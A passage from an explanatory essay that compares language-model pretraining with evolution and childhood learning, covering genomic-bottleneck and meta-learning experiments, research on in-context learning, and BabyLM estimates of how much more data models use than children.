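Epoch AI's summary gives $2.5\times10^{24}$ training operations for PaLM, a Google model from 2022. The largest Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, and the same rule puts it at about $4\times10^{25}$. Companies rarely publish figures for their newest models, which have probably used more. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an analysis of data from 2020 to 2025 that found Cotra had underestimated how fast effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would grow.

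If the estimate for the brain is right, pretraining has therefore used several times to several tens of times as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years. Evolution used at least $10^{15}$ times as much as any of these runs, and even a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would fall fourteen orders of magnitude short of evolution's total. Pretraining looks far more like a lifetime than like evolution in the amount of computation it uses, which favours Byrnes's way of matching the stages.

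However, the amount of computation used is a poor guide to the amount of information gained. Dividing Cotra's total by the capacity of the genome gives more than $10^{31}$ operations per bit for evolution, compared with about $6\times10^{12}$ per bit of weights for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Part of the gap comes from her counting every animal, including the great majority that were not our ancestors. The rest arises because selection provides such a crude signal.

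### How a short genome makes a large brain

Zador calls the mismatch between the size of the genome and the size of the brain the genomic bottleneck. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to encode rules for wiring them.

Biologists know some of these rules. Neurons carry molecules on their surface that act as labels, and growing nerve fibres use these labels to find their targets. Many brain regions also consist of similar columns of cells, so the same instructions can be reused. Such rules can explain repeated structures like those in the retina, but they don't obviously explain how a spider can build a web or why a rat is born afraid of the smell of a fox, since those behaviours require specific circuits.

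Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could produce circuits like that. They used a large artificial network, which does a task and represents the brain, and a smaller one, which represents the genome and only generates the large network's weights. Every neuron in the large network has a label, a string of ten binary digits in the simplest experiment. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair of neurons produces a complete set of weights.

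Training alternated between the large network and the small one. The researchers started the large network with random weights and trained it briefly on its task. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its imperfect copy as the large network's new starting point. After 500 rounds, they tested the large network with weights straight from the genome, without further training, on images not used in training.

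The first task was to recognise handwritten digits, using a network with 636,010 weights and other adjustable numbers. Ordinary training from random weights raised its score from 10% correct, which is chance, to about 98%. A genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller than the network, produced a network that scored 94% before any training of its own. A genome 1,038 times smaller than the network produced one that scored 79%. When the researchers shuffled the weights that the genome had generated, the score fell to chance, so it depended on the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical size.

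The second task was to sort small colour photographs into ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. A genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy at birth, compared with 89% after full training. The approach also worked on a simple video game, where performance at birth stayed excellent at about 3,500-fold compression. To the researchers' surprise, the photograph networks started further along the same learning curve as untrained ones but didn't learn any faster.

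Zador had predicted that a bottleneck would also favour rules that carry over to new situations. Shuvaev and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this:

| From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pictures of clothes | Somewhat slower learning than from random weights |
| Photographs, all nine layers | House numbers | As fast as copying the full weights, with roughly a hundred times fewer numbers |
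| Photographs, first layer only | House numbers | Half correct after 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 with the full weights |
| Photographs, last two layers only | House numbers | Slower learning than from random weights |

The first layers of an image network usually detect edges and other simple features, which are useful for almost any picture, while the last layers are specific to the categories it has learned. Compression helped when the network had learned general features, but not otherwise. Shuvaev and colleagues think the digit task was too simple to make the network learn anything general.

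Their most suggestive result came from a simulated cheetah that earns rewards for running forward. Networks trained in the usual way often learned tricks, such as making the cheetah tumble on its head or slide on its back, that scored about as well as running. Networks that started from a compressed genome made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but those from the genome recovered within a few hundred attempts, while the others learned much more slowly because they had to unlearn their tricks. Zador expected this kind of benefit from a small genome. But the network had only 6,092 adjustable numbers and the compression was less than fivefold, so the result is weak evidence about brains or language models.

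The experiment also differs from biology in how the genome improves. The small network learns by gradient descent instead of selection, and it learns directly from weights that the large one acquired in training, as if parents could write what they had learned into their children's DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge both differences and say that the net effect is similar to Darwinian evolution. They show that genomes this small exist for these tasks, but not that natural selection would find them.

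They also fell far short of the compression that a human brain needs. Their largest compression ratio with good performance was in the thousands, while the ratio between the information in our brain's wiring and in our genome is in the hundreds of thousands. The smallest genome their method needs grows slowly as the network gets larger, roughly in line with the number of binary digits in each neuron's label, and 37 digits would be enough to label every neuron in the brain. But a genome that small might not be able to specify a brain that does anything useful. Lifetime learning also shapes much of the human brain, so the genome doesn't need to specify the adult brain.

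### Rules and facts

All of Shuvaev's tasks are skills. A skill can fit into a small genome because the weights behind it follow patterns, and a rule can describe a pattern in far less space than a list of the weights. Most facts have no such pattern. You can't work out the capital of Mongolia from the capital of Peru, so a learner that needs both has to store both.

The English Wikipedia has roughly five billion words. At about 5 bits a word, close to what the best compression programs achieve, its text would take up about 3 gigabytes. That is four times the capacity of the whole genome and about forty times that of the functional part, but only 2% of the space in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. A model doesn't store Wikipedia word for word, and its weights also have to hold everything else it can do. But unlike a genome, it has room to learn facts in bulk.

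Genomes contain a few items that resemble facts, such as monkeys' fear of snakes and sharks' attraction to the smell of blood. These take little information to encode and have stayed useful for a very large number of generations. Selection cannot give a newborn the location of this year's fruit or the name of its mother. The animal stores those in its synapses as it learns them, and they disappear when it dies, unless its species can teach or write.

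Post-training, by contrast, begins with a network that can already summarise the French Revolution and has also learned the internet's mistakes about it. Even a genome as large as a language model would not contain this kind of knowledge, because natural selection has no source of detailed facts.

The difference has drawbacks for the model as well as benefits. In Shuvaev's experiments, the layers that held specific knowledge slowed learning on a new task. A large language model has far more room than those networks to keep old knowledge alongside new, so the interference may be weaker. Karpathy's proposal to discard most of a model's facts would amount to deliberately adding a bottleneck.

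## Does pretraining produce a learner, as evolution did?

Patel objects that evolution supplies a method of finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. This objection is much weaker if pretraining also produces something that can learn.

### Two loops in symbols

Machine-learning researchers use the name meta-learning, or learning to learn, for a process in which an inner loop trains a network and an outer loop improves the starting point according to how the training went. The philosopher Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, uses it as a model of evolution. In slightly simplified notation:

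$$\text{inner loop:}\quad \theta_{n+1}=A(\theta_n,e_n)\qquad\qquad \text{outer loop:}\quad \max_{\theta_0,\,A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}S(\theta_n)\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights at birth, $e_n$ is the learner's experience at step $n$, and $A$ is the learning rule that turns one set of weights into the next. $S(\theta_n)$ is the learner's score at step $n$, the sum runs over a lifetime of $N$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the environments the learner might be born into. The inner loop changes the weights during life, while the outer loop can change only the starting weights and the learning rule.

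Grimmer's example is a bird species in which each generation has to learn to recognise a new set of predators. If a bird has a 2% chance of dying each time it misses one, a slow learner that makes 30 mistakes in its youth has a $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, chance of living to breed. A bird that makes only 10 mistakes has an 82% chance, even if both end up equally good at spotting predators. Selection therefore acts on the whole course of learning, which is why the formula includes a sum and not just a final score.

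The outer loop can raise the total by building the right answers into $\theta_0$ or by improving the learning rule. If the predators never changed, selection would favour birds that needed less and less practice, until they recognised the predators at birth. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that each generation first had to learn becomes innate because selection favours those that learn it sooner. When the predators keep changing, innate knowledge of last year's predators is useless and selection favours quick learning. In Grimmer's model, the environment determines how much a species evolves of innate knowledge and of learning ability.

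### How far pretraining fits

We can write the aim of pretraining in a similar way:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\sum_{t}-\log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

The average is over documents $d$, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to that token. If we treat each document as a short lifetime, the sum scores the whole lifetime, as it does for the birds. The weights stay fixed within a document, so they serve as both $\theta_0$ and $A$. They hold the information the model starts with, and they determine how it uses each new token.

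But the formula doesn't reward learning as such. If a document mentions the capital of Mongolia, the model can predict the name from a fact stored in its weights. It gains from learning within the document only when the earlier tokens contain something the weights don't, such as the name of a character in an unpublished novel. Researchers can force a network to learn within each training sequence by reassigning the labels every time, which makes memorized labels useless, but web text isn't arranged that way.

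The inner learner also loses what it learned when the document ends. Karpathy told Patel that he thinks of a person's day as filling a context window, and of sleep as distilling some of it into the brain's weights. Language models, he said, have no equivalent of that step. Patel asked whether an outer loop that scored many sessions together would make models learn to keep notes or update themselves, as pretraining made them learn within a prompt. Karpathy wasn't persuaded, because the model starts each session in exactly the same state. He would rather build the missing step directly, perhaps as a small set of extra weights for each user.

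### Evolving a better starting point

Evolution rewards a good response to later learning, but pretraining can't reward weights that respond well to post-training. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, imitated evolution's kind of selection with small networks. In each generation, every network trained briefly by gradient descent, and the three that did best afterwards became the likely parents of the next. Each child inherited its parent's weights from before that training, plus random noise. What a network learned could therefore help it have offspring, but the offspring didn't inherit what it had learned. In the genome experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, by contrast, the learned weights fed back into the genome.

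One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and selection alone each produced networks that kept the pole up for all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks kept it up for about five steps, no better than untrained ones. Their movements still matched those of the successful networks more often than chance, so selection had some effect.

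The other task was to connect things with their attributes. Given "canary" and "can", for example, the network should answer grow, move, fly and sing. Again the networks got no better at the task over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Vazquez gave them ordinary training, a network from the last generation passed 99% accuracy after 148 passes through the data, while networks with random weights needed 1,597 on average. Ordinary networks also learn to tell plants from animals before they learn to tell birds from fish, whereas the evolved ones learned the distinctions at every level at once.

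The paper appeared in eLife as a preprint with public reviews, and Midler and Vazquez have not yet revised it. In its assessment, eLife called the study useful but the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer points out that these networks inherit a complete set of connections, while a species can't inherit a complete set of brain connections. The same reviewer doubts that selection caused the improvement, and asks for a comparison in which a network repeatedly trains for a few steps and receives some noise, without any selection. This reviewer also considers a single problem a poor model of evolution, which prepares animals for many tasks that affect their survival. The other reviewer thinks the method isn't new. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had networks inherit the settings their parents had before learning, and in 2020 other researchers published a nearly identical algorithm.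 This reviewer also suspects that selection merely pushed the network's internal representations of the items apart, which would make the task easier without making the network a better learner.

The most serious objection for the comparison with pretraining is that the experiment used a single task. The canary could fly in every generation, so the experiment resembles the birds whose predators never change, and it can't show whether evolved weights would help with anything new. The repeated runs from the last generation all took exactly 148 passes, which suggests that they started from one network, so the figure may describe a single lucky lineage. With 100 networks, 100 passes each and 4,000 generations, selection also took about 40 million passes through the data to shorten learning by about 1,450. Still, the experiment shows that testing networks before they learn can miss an inherited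 advantage that only matters once learning begins.

### What makes a model learn from its prompt

In-context learning is the better candidate for an inner loop in language models, because it came out of pretraining without anyone designing it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022) looked for the features of the data that produce it. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each layer of a transformer can gather information from any earlier position in the sequence.

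Each training sequence had eight labelled pictures of characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Every character kept its label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. But in "bursty" sequences the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead read its label from there. To find out which it did, Chan's group tested it on two characters from outside the training set, labelled 0 and 1 at random, so that memorised labels couldn't help.

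Networks trained on burstier data learned better from the sequence and memorised less. Using more characters, each appearing less often, had the same effect, as did giving one character several possible labels. Text has all of these features. An unusual surname is missing from most documents but appears dozens of times in a few, and a word like "bank" keeps one meaning within a document but not between documents. In most of the experiments, networks either learned from the sequence or memorised. They did both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in natural languages. Older recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, failed to learn from the sequence when trained on the same data.

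In-context learning doesn't depend on human language, however. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 rules for changing a string of eight bits, such as reversing it or swapping its halves. They translated examples of each rule into symbols that different models could process, such as amino acids for a protein model and the four chemical letters for a DNA model. As a control, they shuffled the outputs among the examples. Models of six kinds of data (text, DNA, proteins, images, time series and number sequences) did better with the correct pairings than with the shuffled ones, and in all but images the correct pairings tended to help with the same rules. A chess model gained nothing and a music model only a little, so structured data alone isn't enough. Two of the models had probably trained on data that included similar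 puzzles, but that can't explain the results for proteins and DNA.

### What the inner learner computes

The simplest known mechanism is the induction head, a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports earlier work showing that induction heads form very early in pretraining in models of every size with at least two layers.

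The 2025 paper also notes that some researchers attribute most in-context learning to these heads. Breslow and colleagues consider this kind of copying a weaker ability than working out a rule from examples.

For working out a rule, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a more interesting mechanism. Suppose that a prompt gives pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ that obey a hidden rule $y = wx$, followed by a new input $x_q$. Ordinary gradient descent would start from $w=0$, measure the error on the $N$ examples and take a step of size $\eta$. After one step its prediction would be

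$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i\,x_q)$$

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, this gives $0.2\times(6+24)=6$, which is correct. The formula multiplies the new input by each earlier input and uses the results to weight the earlier outputs. A transformer layer does much the same when it compares the current token with earlier ones and adds up information from them. It can therefore carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt without changing its own weights.

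Von Oswald and colleagues showed that this is possible, then trained networks on such problems to see whether they would learn the solution themselves. A single layer almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead learn a second-order method, which uses curvature from the start and needs fewer steps. Either way, the outer loop produced a learning algorithm.

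Every training problem in these experiments was new, though, so the network had nothing to memorise. The experimenters also simplified the layers by removing one standard operation. Von Oswald's group expects the findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The findings support Karpathy's guess that a small version of gradient descent might run inside a language model, but they don't show that it does.

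### When learning gives way to memory

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the handwriting experiment with up to 50 million training steps rather than the original 500,000. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling. The networks had switched to recalling memorised labels, even though reading the label from the sequence would always have worked. Making the networks deeper didn't prevent the switch. Training on more characters slowed it down, and penalising large weights seemed to stop it.

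Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the final strategy is a hybrid, in which the network uses its memory to choose between the labels in the sequence. When they swapped the two labels, the network followed the sequence early in training but followed its memory later. The two strategies share most of the second layer's machinery, and in-context learning appeared quickly only because the slower strategy was also building that machinery. In-context learning lasted when the final picture exactly matched an earlier one.

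Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict which strategy a model will use by treating the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising every training task fits the data better but takes a more complicated network, so the model uses the general strategy at first and switches to memorisation as it sees more data. The time before this switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

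Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest that in some conditions the switch never comes. Their two-layer networks predicted sequences in which each symbol depended only on the one before, according to one of $K$ tables of probabilities. A network could work out which table a sequence came from and look up the stored probabilities. Or it could ignore the stored tables and estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself:

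$$\hat p(j\mid i)=\frac{\text{number of times } j \text{ has followed } i}{\text{number of times } i \text{ has occurred}}$$

Networks trained on few tables memorised them, while those trained on more learned to count first and memorised the tables later. The counting phase grew longer as $K$ approached a second threshold. Gibson's group thinks that above this threshold a network would keep counting indefinitely, because it can't reliably store and retrieve so many tables. This is close to Zador's argument that a genome too small for detailed solutions favours general rules.

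The fading looks like the Baldwin effect, since the network ends up storing in its weights what it first had to work out in each sequence. It happens in these experiments because the same characters and tables recur many thousands of times. Pretraining text is far more varied, so a language model's in-context learning is probably more durable, but we can't estimate how much more from thresholds measured in two-layer networks.

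### Knowledge and the "cognitive core"

Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things, storing knowledge and building problem-solving circuits. He calls the circuits, stripped of most of the knowledge, the "cognitive core."

He also gave an example of models relying too heavily on what they remember. In 2025 he wrote nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot from start to finish. Several processors have to combine their results during training, and he had written his own routine for this. The coding models he tried kept suggesting that he replace it with the standard one. Coding models have improved since then. The failure resembles the one in Singh's label-swapping test, where the network gave the answer it remembered instead of the one the prompt pointed to.

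Small networks offer some evidence that the ability to learn can be separated from stored knowledge. When Singh and colleagues penalised large weights in the 2023 experiment, in-context learning persisted while the memorised labels seemed to fade. Gibson and colleagues found that memorising and counting use different circuits in the second layer. If Midler and Vazquez's result holds up, their evolved networks came to learn faster with almost no knowledge of the task.

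But "unrelated" is too strong, because in the 2025 experiments the two strategies shared circuits and one helped the other form. Removing the memory too early might therefore have prevented the learning. Both also come from the same training signal, which rewards whichever predicts the next token better. Some skills also require knowledge. A model can learn a made-up rule for strings of bits without knowing any facts, but it can't follow an instruction in French without knowing French, or fix a program without knowing the programming language. A useful core would have to keep much of what Karpathy counts as knowledge, and could safely drop only the facts that a user or a search engine can put in the prompt.

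## Why do language models need so much more text than children?

A trained language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, but it first has to gain that ability through pretraining, which uses far more words than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. They have much higher sample efficiency than any language model, meaning they learn more from the same amount of data.

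### Measuring the gap

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by recording samples of speech and extrapolating. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the upper limit at about a million words a month, and estimates about 100,000 a month for children who hear little speech. Later, reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which brings Frank's upper estimate for a literate 20-year-old to 400 million.

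| Age | Words, low estimate | Words, high estimate | How many times larger Llama 3's training text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 60 million | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| 10 | 12 million | 120 million | 94,000 to 940,000 |
| 20 | 30 million | 400 million | 28,000 to 375,000 |

The figures for ages 5 and 20 are Frank's, and those for age 10 follow from his monthly rates. In the last column, a token equals three quarters of a word, the ratio Frank uses on his blog, Babies Learning Language (2023), so Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. A child who heard a million words a month would need more than 900,000 years to hear that many.

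In 2023 Frank compared people with older models and put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). GPT-3's training text, for instance, is about a thousand times what the literate 20-year-old in his comparison has taken in. Frank (2025), in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models*, raised the estimate to at least three or four orders, and sometimes six. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and that a person takes in about 200 million by adulthood, a ratio of at least 50,000 and possibly over a million.

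These ratios compare different kinds of learning. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bigger is not always better* that 17% of Llama 3's training text was computer code, and that such training sets cover dozens of languages. Frank adds that researchers give models hard exams but children simple tasks with plenty of help, so we don't know exactly how far apart their abilities are. He expects a large gap to remain after fairer tests.

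### What a model learns from a child's share of words

In 2023 Frank also wrote that a model trained on a human amount of text could at best produce incoherent autocompletion. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began the same year, has produced better evidence. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, a little more than a child encounters by age 12. A smaller contest allows 10 million, about two to five years' worth.

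*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge's first round, which drew 162 models. More than half of the text the organisers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, including film subtitles and recorded conversations. Only about 5% was speech addressed to children, because fewer than 10 million words of it exist as transcripts.

The BLiMP test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair that differs in a small grammatical detail. GLUE contains tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. MSGS measures the model's prior. Its training examples fit both a grammatical rule, such as "the sentence contains an adjective", and a superficial one, such as "the sentence contains the word *the*". New examples then show which rule the model adopted. A score of 1 means it always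 chose the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always chose the superficial one.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| OPT-125M, an ordinary small model | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
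| OPT-125M | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The best entries came within about three points of human scores on BLiMP. ELC-BERT, trained on 10 million words, did better than OPT-125M trained on 100 million, so on these tests a better design more than made up for having a tenth of the data. ELC-BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, while a chatbot's network predicts each token only from the text before it. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easier text first, but this mostly failed.

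ELC-BERT's overall lead over Llama 2 means less than it seems to. The organisers removed test items with words that were rare in the small corpus, and they trained ELC-BERT further on each GLUE task, while Llama 2 had only examples in its prompt. Without further training, the organisers' own small baseline models did no better than guessing on GLUE. Frank's remark about autocompletion underestimated these models' grammar, but he was right that models of this size don't learn from their prompts.

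Later rounds have made less progress. In 2024, models trained with more computation tended to score better, so in 2025 the organisers limited models to about ten passes through the text, because they considered hundreds of repetitions implausible as a model of childhood. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new winner on 100 million words scored 58.4 on language tasks, while GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, scored up to 63.0 under the new limit. On 10 million words the new winner was ahead by one point. Some models matched a 70-billion-weight Llama on grammar, but all fell short of it and of people on GLUE. In one paper from the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

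*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the current round, which adds a contest in which entrants divide 100 million words between English, Dutch and Chinese. The text comes from *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection that covers 45 languages. Until now, nearly all the evidence has come from English. The organisers also cleaned the original corpus after other researchers found that it contained more hateful text than the data used to train some larger models.

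### What children are born with

One of Frank's explanations for the gap is that evolution prepares children to learn. Some developmental psychologists think infants have innate "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, while others think the structure of the brain leads them to acquire it quickly. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says in MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* that AI can "start very dumb and become very smart", while people are intelligent about simple things from the beginning and build on that. Amodei told Patel that the human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs.

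The case is strongest for sight. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a set of 388 puzzles such as following a line through a tangle or matching shapes. The best model tested, a version of Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7% right, while adults got 94.1%. On a smaller set of puzzles, most of the models tested did worse than the average three-year-old. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. The comparison also can't separate what a child inherits from what it has practised, because a three-year-old has already spent about 13,000 waking hours looking at things.

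BabyLM weakens the case that children have an innate advantage in learning grammar. Wilcox and colleagues argue that a model with no built-in knowledge of language can test Chomsky's claim that children must be born with some grammar, provided the model gets no more data than a child does. The BabyLM models' success suggests that much of grammar can be learned from that much text. Wilcox and colleagues don't claim that children learn it the same way, and the early BabyLM winners went over the text many more times than a child could.

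The genome can hold only a limited amount of information, so what evolution provides is more likely to be a tendency to notice faces or follow moving objects than a store of detailed knowledge.

### Seeing, doing and being taught

A child who hears "ball" is often looking at one or holding it, while a language model has to work out what a ball is from sentences about balls. Scientific American reports an experiment in which a simple model learned to match some nouns to pictures using 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours, so even a small sample of ordinary experience contains enough to learn what some words mean.

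Models have done less well on broader tests. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* describes the EgoBabyVLM challenge, in which models had to make sense of about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by infants and toddlers. The most advanced ones did worse than expected. Adding pictures to BabyLM training hasn't helped either. Gul and colleagues report that no entry using images beat the organisers' own models, and the image contest has now closed. The poor results may partly reflect the image data the organisers supplied, as Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge.

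Children born blind learn to talk, so sight can't be essential for grammar. It probably matters more for common sense. The 2025 BabyLM models scored below 60% on a test of basic world knowledge, where guessing between two sentences would give 50%. People seldom write down that a cup falls when you let go of it, because everyone has seen it happen. A child can learn this from one dropped cup, while a model has to infer it from indirect mentions across a lot of text. This is the best reason to think that part of the gap comes from having only text.

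Frank's remaining explanation is social. Adults simplify what they say to children, respond to what interests them, and answer their questions. The framework described in *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, also attributes children's speed to how they learn rather than how much language they receive. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Padraic Monaghan, a co-author of the framework, stresses the value of a rich, varied and social environment.

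Experiments with models have so far given little support to the idea that children need less language because of how adults speak and respond to them. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) compared training on speech to children with training on Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found inconsistent results. The 2025 BabyLM challenge allowed a larger model to act as a teacher. In the best entry, the model wrote endings to stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, but none of the taught models beat those trained on plain text. How much adults speak to children also varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups, yet children in all of them learn to talk.

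A program that scores a model's stories is very unlike a parent. A method that lets the learner steer its training worked a little better. The 2025 winner on 10 million words hid the words the model was currently worst at predicting, so the model practiced most on its weak points. Children may do something similar when they lose interest in what they already understand and keep asking about what they don't.

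### Better learning, or old abilities reused?

Sutskever accepts that evolution explains some of the gap. Our ancestors needed to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so he thinks people probably have very strong priors for all three. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving, although a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours because the hardest part is already in place.

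Mathematics and programming are different, he told Patel, because they hardly existed until recently, so natural selection had no time to prepare people for them. If people still learn them quickly and do them reliably, he argued, the reason is probably not a complicated prior, and people might have "just better machine learning, period." He grants that models already outperform the average person in both subjects, but claims that people are better at learning them.

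Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever compares models to the first. Patel wondered whether pretraining alone gives a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice.

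One reply to Sutskever is that people learn new subjects with abilities that evolved for older purposes. Writing is only about five thousand years old, but a reader uses eyes that evolved to recognise objects and a brain that already understands speech. Arithmetic might build on a rough sense of quantity, geometry on finding one's way around, and programming on planning and giving instructions. On this view, people should easily learn recent skills that resemble old ones and struggle with those that don't.

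That is roughly what happens. Nearly every child learns to talk without lessons, but reading and arithmetic take years of teaching, and few adults can reliably multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. Programming comes easily to only some people, and Sutskever's second student is unusually gifted. His argument depends on people being quick and reliable in subjects that evolution never prepared them for, but most people are neither quick nor reliable at mathematics.

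Still, the reply doesn't fully explain how people learn from so few examples. A pupil who solves 20 problems on each of 190 school days a year solves about 46,000 in 12 years. That is enough to learn most of school mathematics, and a model's training uses far more. The pupil also has to apply a sense of quantity or space to problems that sense didn't evolve for, and Sutskever thinks models are bad at this kind of generalisation. If these evolved abilities are general enough to help with algebra, they are hard to tell apart from a better learning algorithm.

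Evolution would be the source in both cases, since a better learning rule also has to come from the genome. The BabyLM results show that how a network learns can matter more than a tenfold increase in data. Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé* describes replay as another possible factor. Princeton researchers trained models on recordings from the first 1,000 days of children's lives, with modest results at first. The models did much better, and learned to recognise thousands of words, after the researchers had them replay short pieces of audio, imitating how human memory consolidates.

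Sutskever believes there is a way to give machines this efficiency, but said he couldn't discuss his ideas publicly. He added that neurons may do more computation than we think, which could be an obstacle.

### What pretraining has to replace

Pretraining has to give a model what a child gets from evolution and from childhood, and it also adds knowledge that no child has. We can roughly estimate how much text goes to each of these.

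A readiness to learn in certain ways seems closest to what evolution contributes, and researchers have measured how much text models need to develop two examples of it. Warstadt and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary networks needed more than a billion words before they preferred grammatical rules to superficial ones on the MSGS benchmark. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that induction heads, the copying mechanism behind much in-context learning, appear after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 2 to 4 billion words. That is 20 to 40 times the BabyLM limit, but less than 0.04% of Llama 3's training text. More complicated ways of learning probably require more text, though better designs can reduce the amount needed, as ELC-BERT did for grammatical preferences.

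*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) filtered a large collection of educational web pages down to what American schools teach by the fifth grade, around age ten or eleven, and trained models of up to 5 billion weights on the result. The filtered text came to 88 billion tokens, or about 66 billion words, which is 550 times the upper estimate for a ten-year-old. The experiment doesn't show that the models needed this much. But 88 billion tokens is only 0.6% of the text Llama 3 was trained on, so over 99% of a large model's text goes beyond a primary-school share. Much of it covers subjects children don't usually know, such as contract law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages.

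The three parts don't separate cleanly, since a chemistry paper also teaches grammar and reasoning. But Li and colleagues show why developers can't easily leave the extra knowledge for later. They made the models larger, post-trained them with reinforcement learning, and gave them examples in the prompt. Each step improved the models' performance on primary-school material, but none meaningfully improved it on anything more advanced. By contrast, a child who has finished fifth grade learns sixth-grade mathematics from a few hundred lessons.

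Some of the text in pretraining probably makes up for how poorly models learn afterward. Sutskever told Patel that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continuing to learn. He would build a system more like a bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

### Counting the data for a new skill

Comparing a baby with a network of random weights is unfair because the baby starts with what it inherited through evolution. A fairer test would compare the baby with a pretrained network and measure how much data each needs to learn something new.

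A BabyLM model has to train on thousands of labelled pairs to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in 2025 the organisers allowed up to 10,000 for each task. Llama 2 scored higher on such tasks using examples in its prompt. A person would need one sentence of explanation and perhaps an example. Pretraining on 2 trillion tokens therefore reduced the data Llama 2 needed for each new task from thousands of examples to a number that would be normal for a person.

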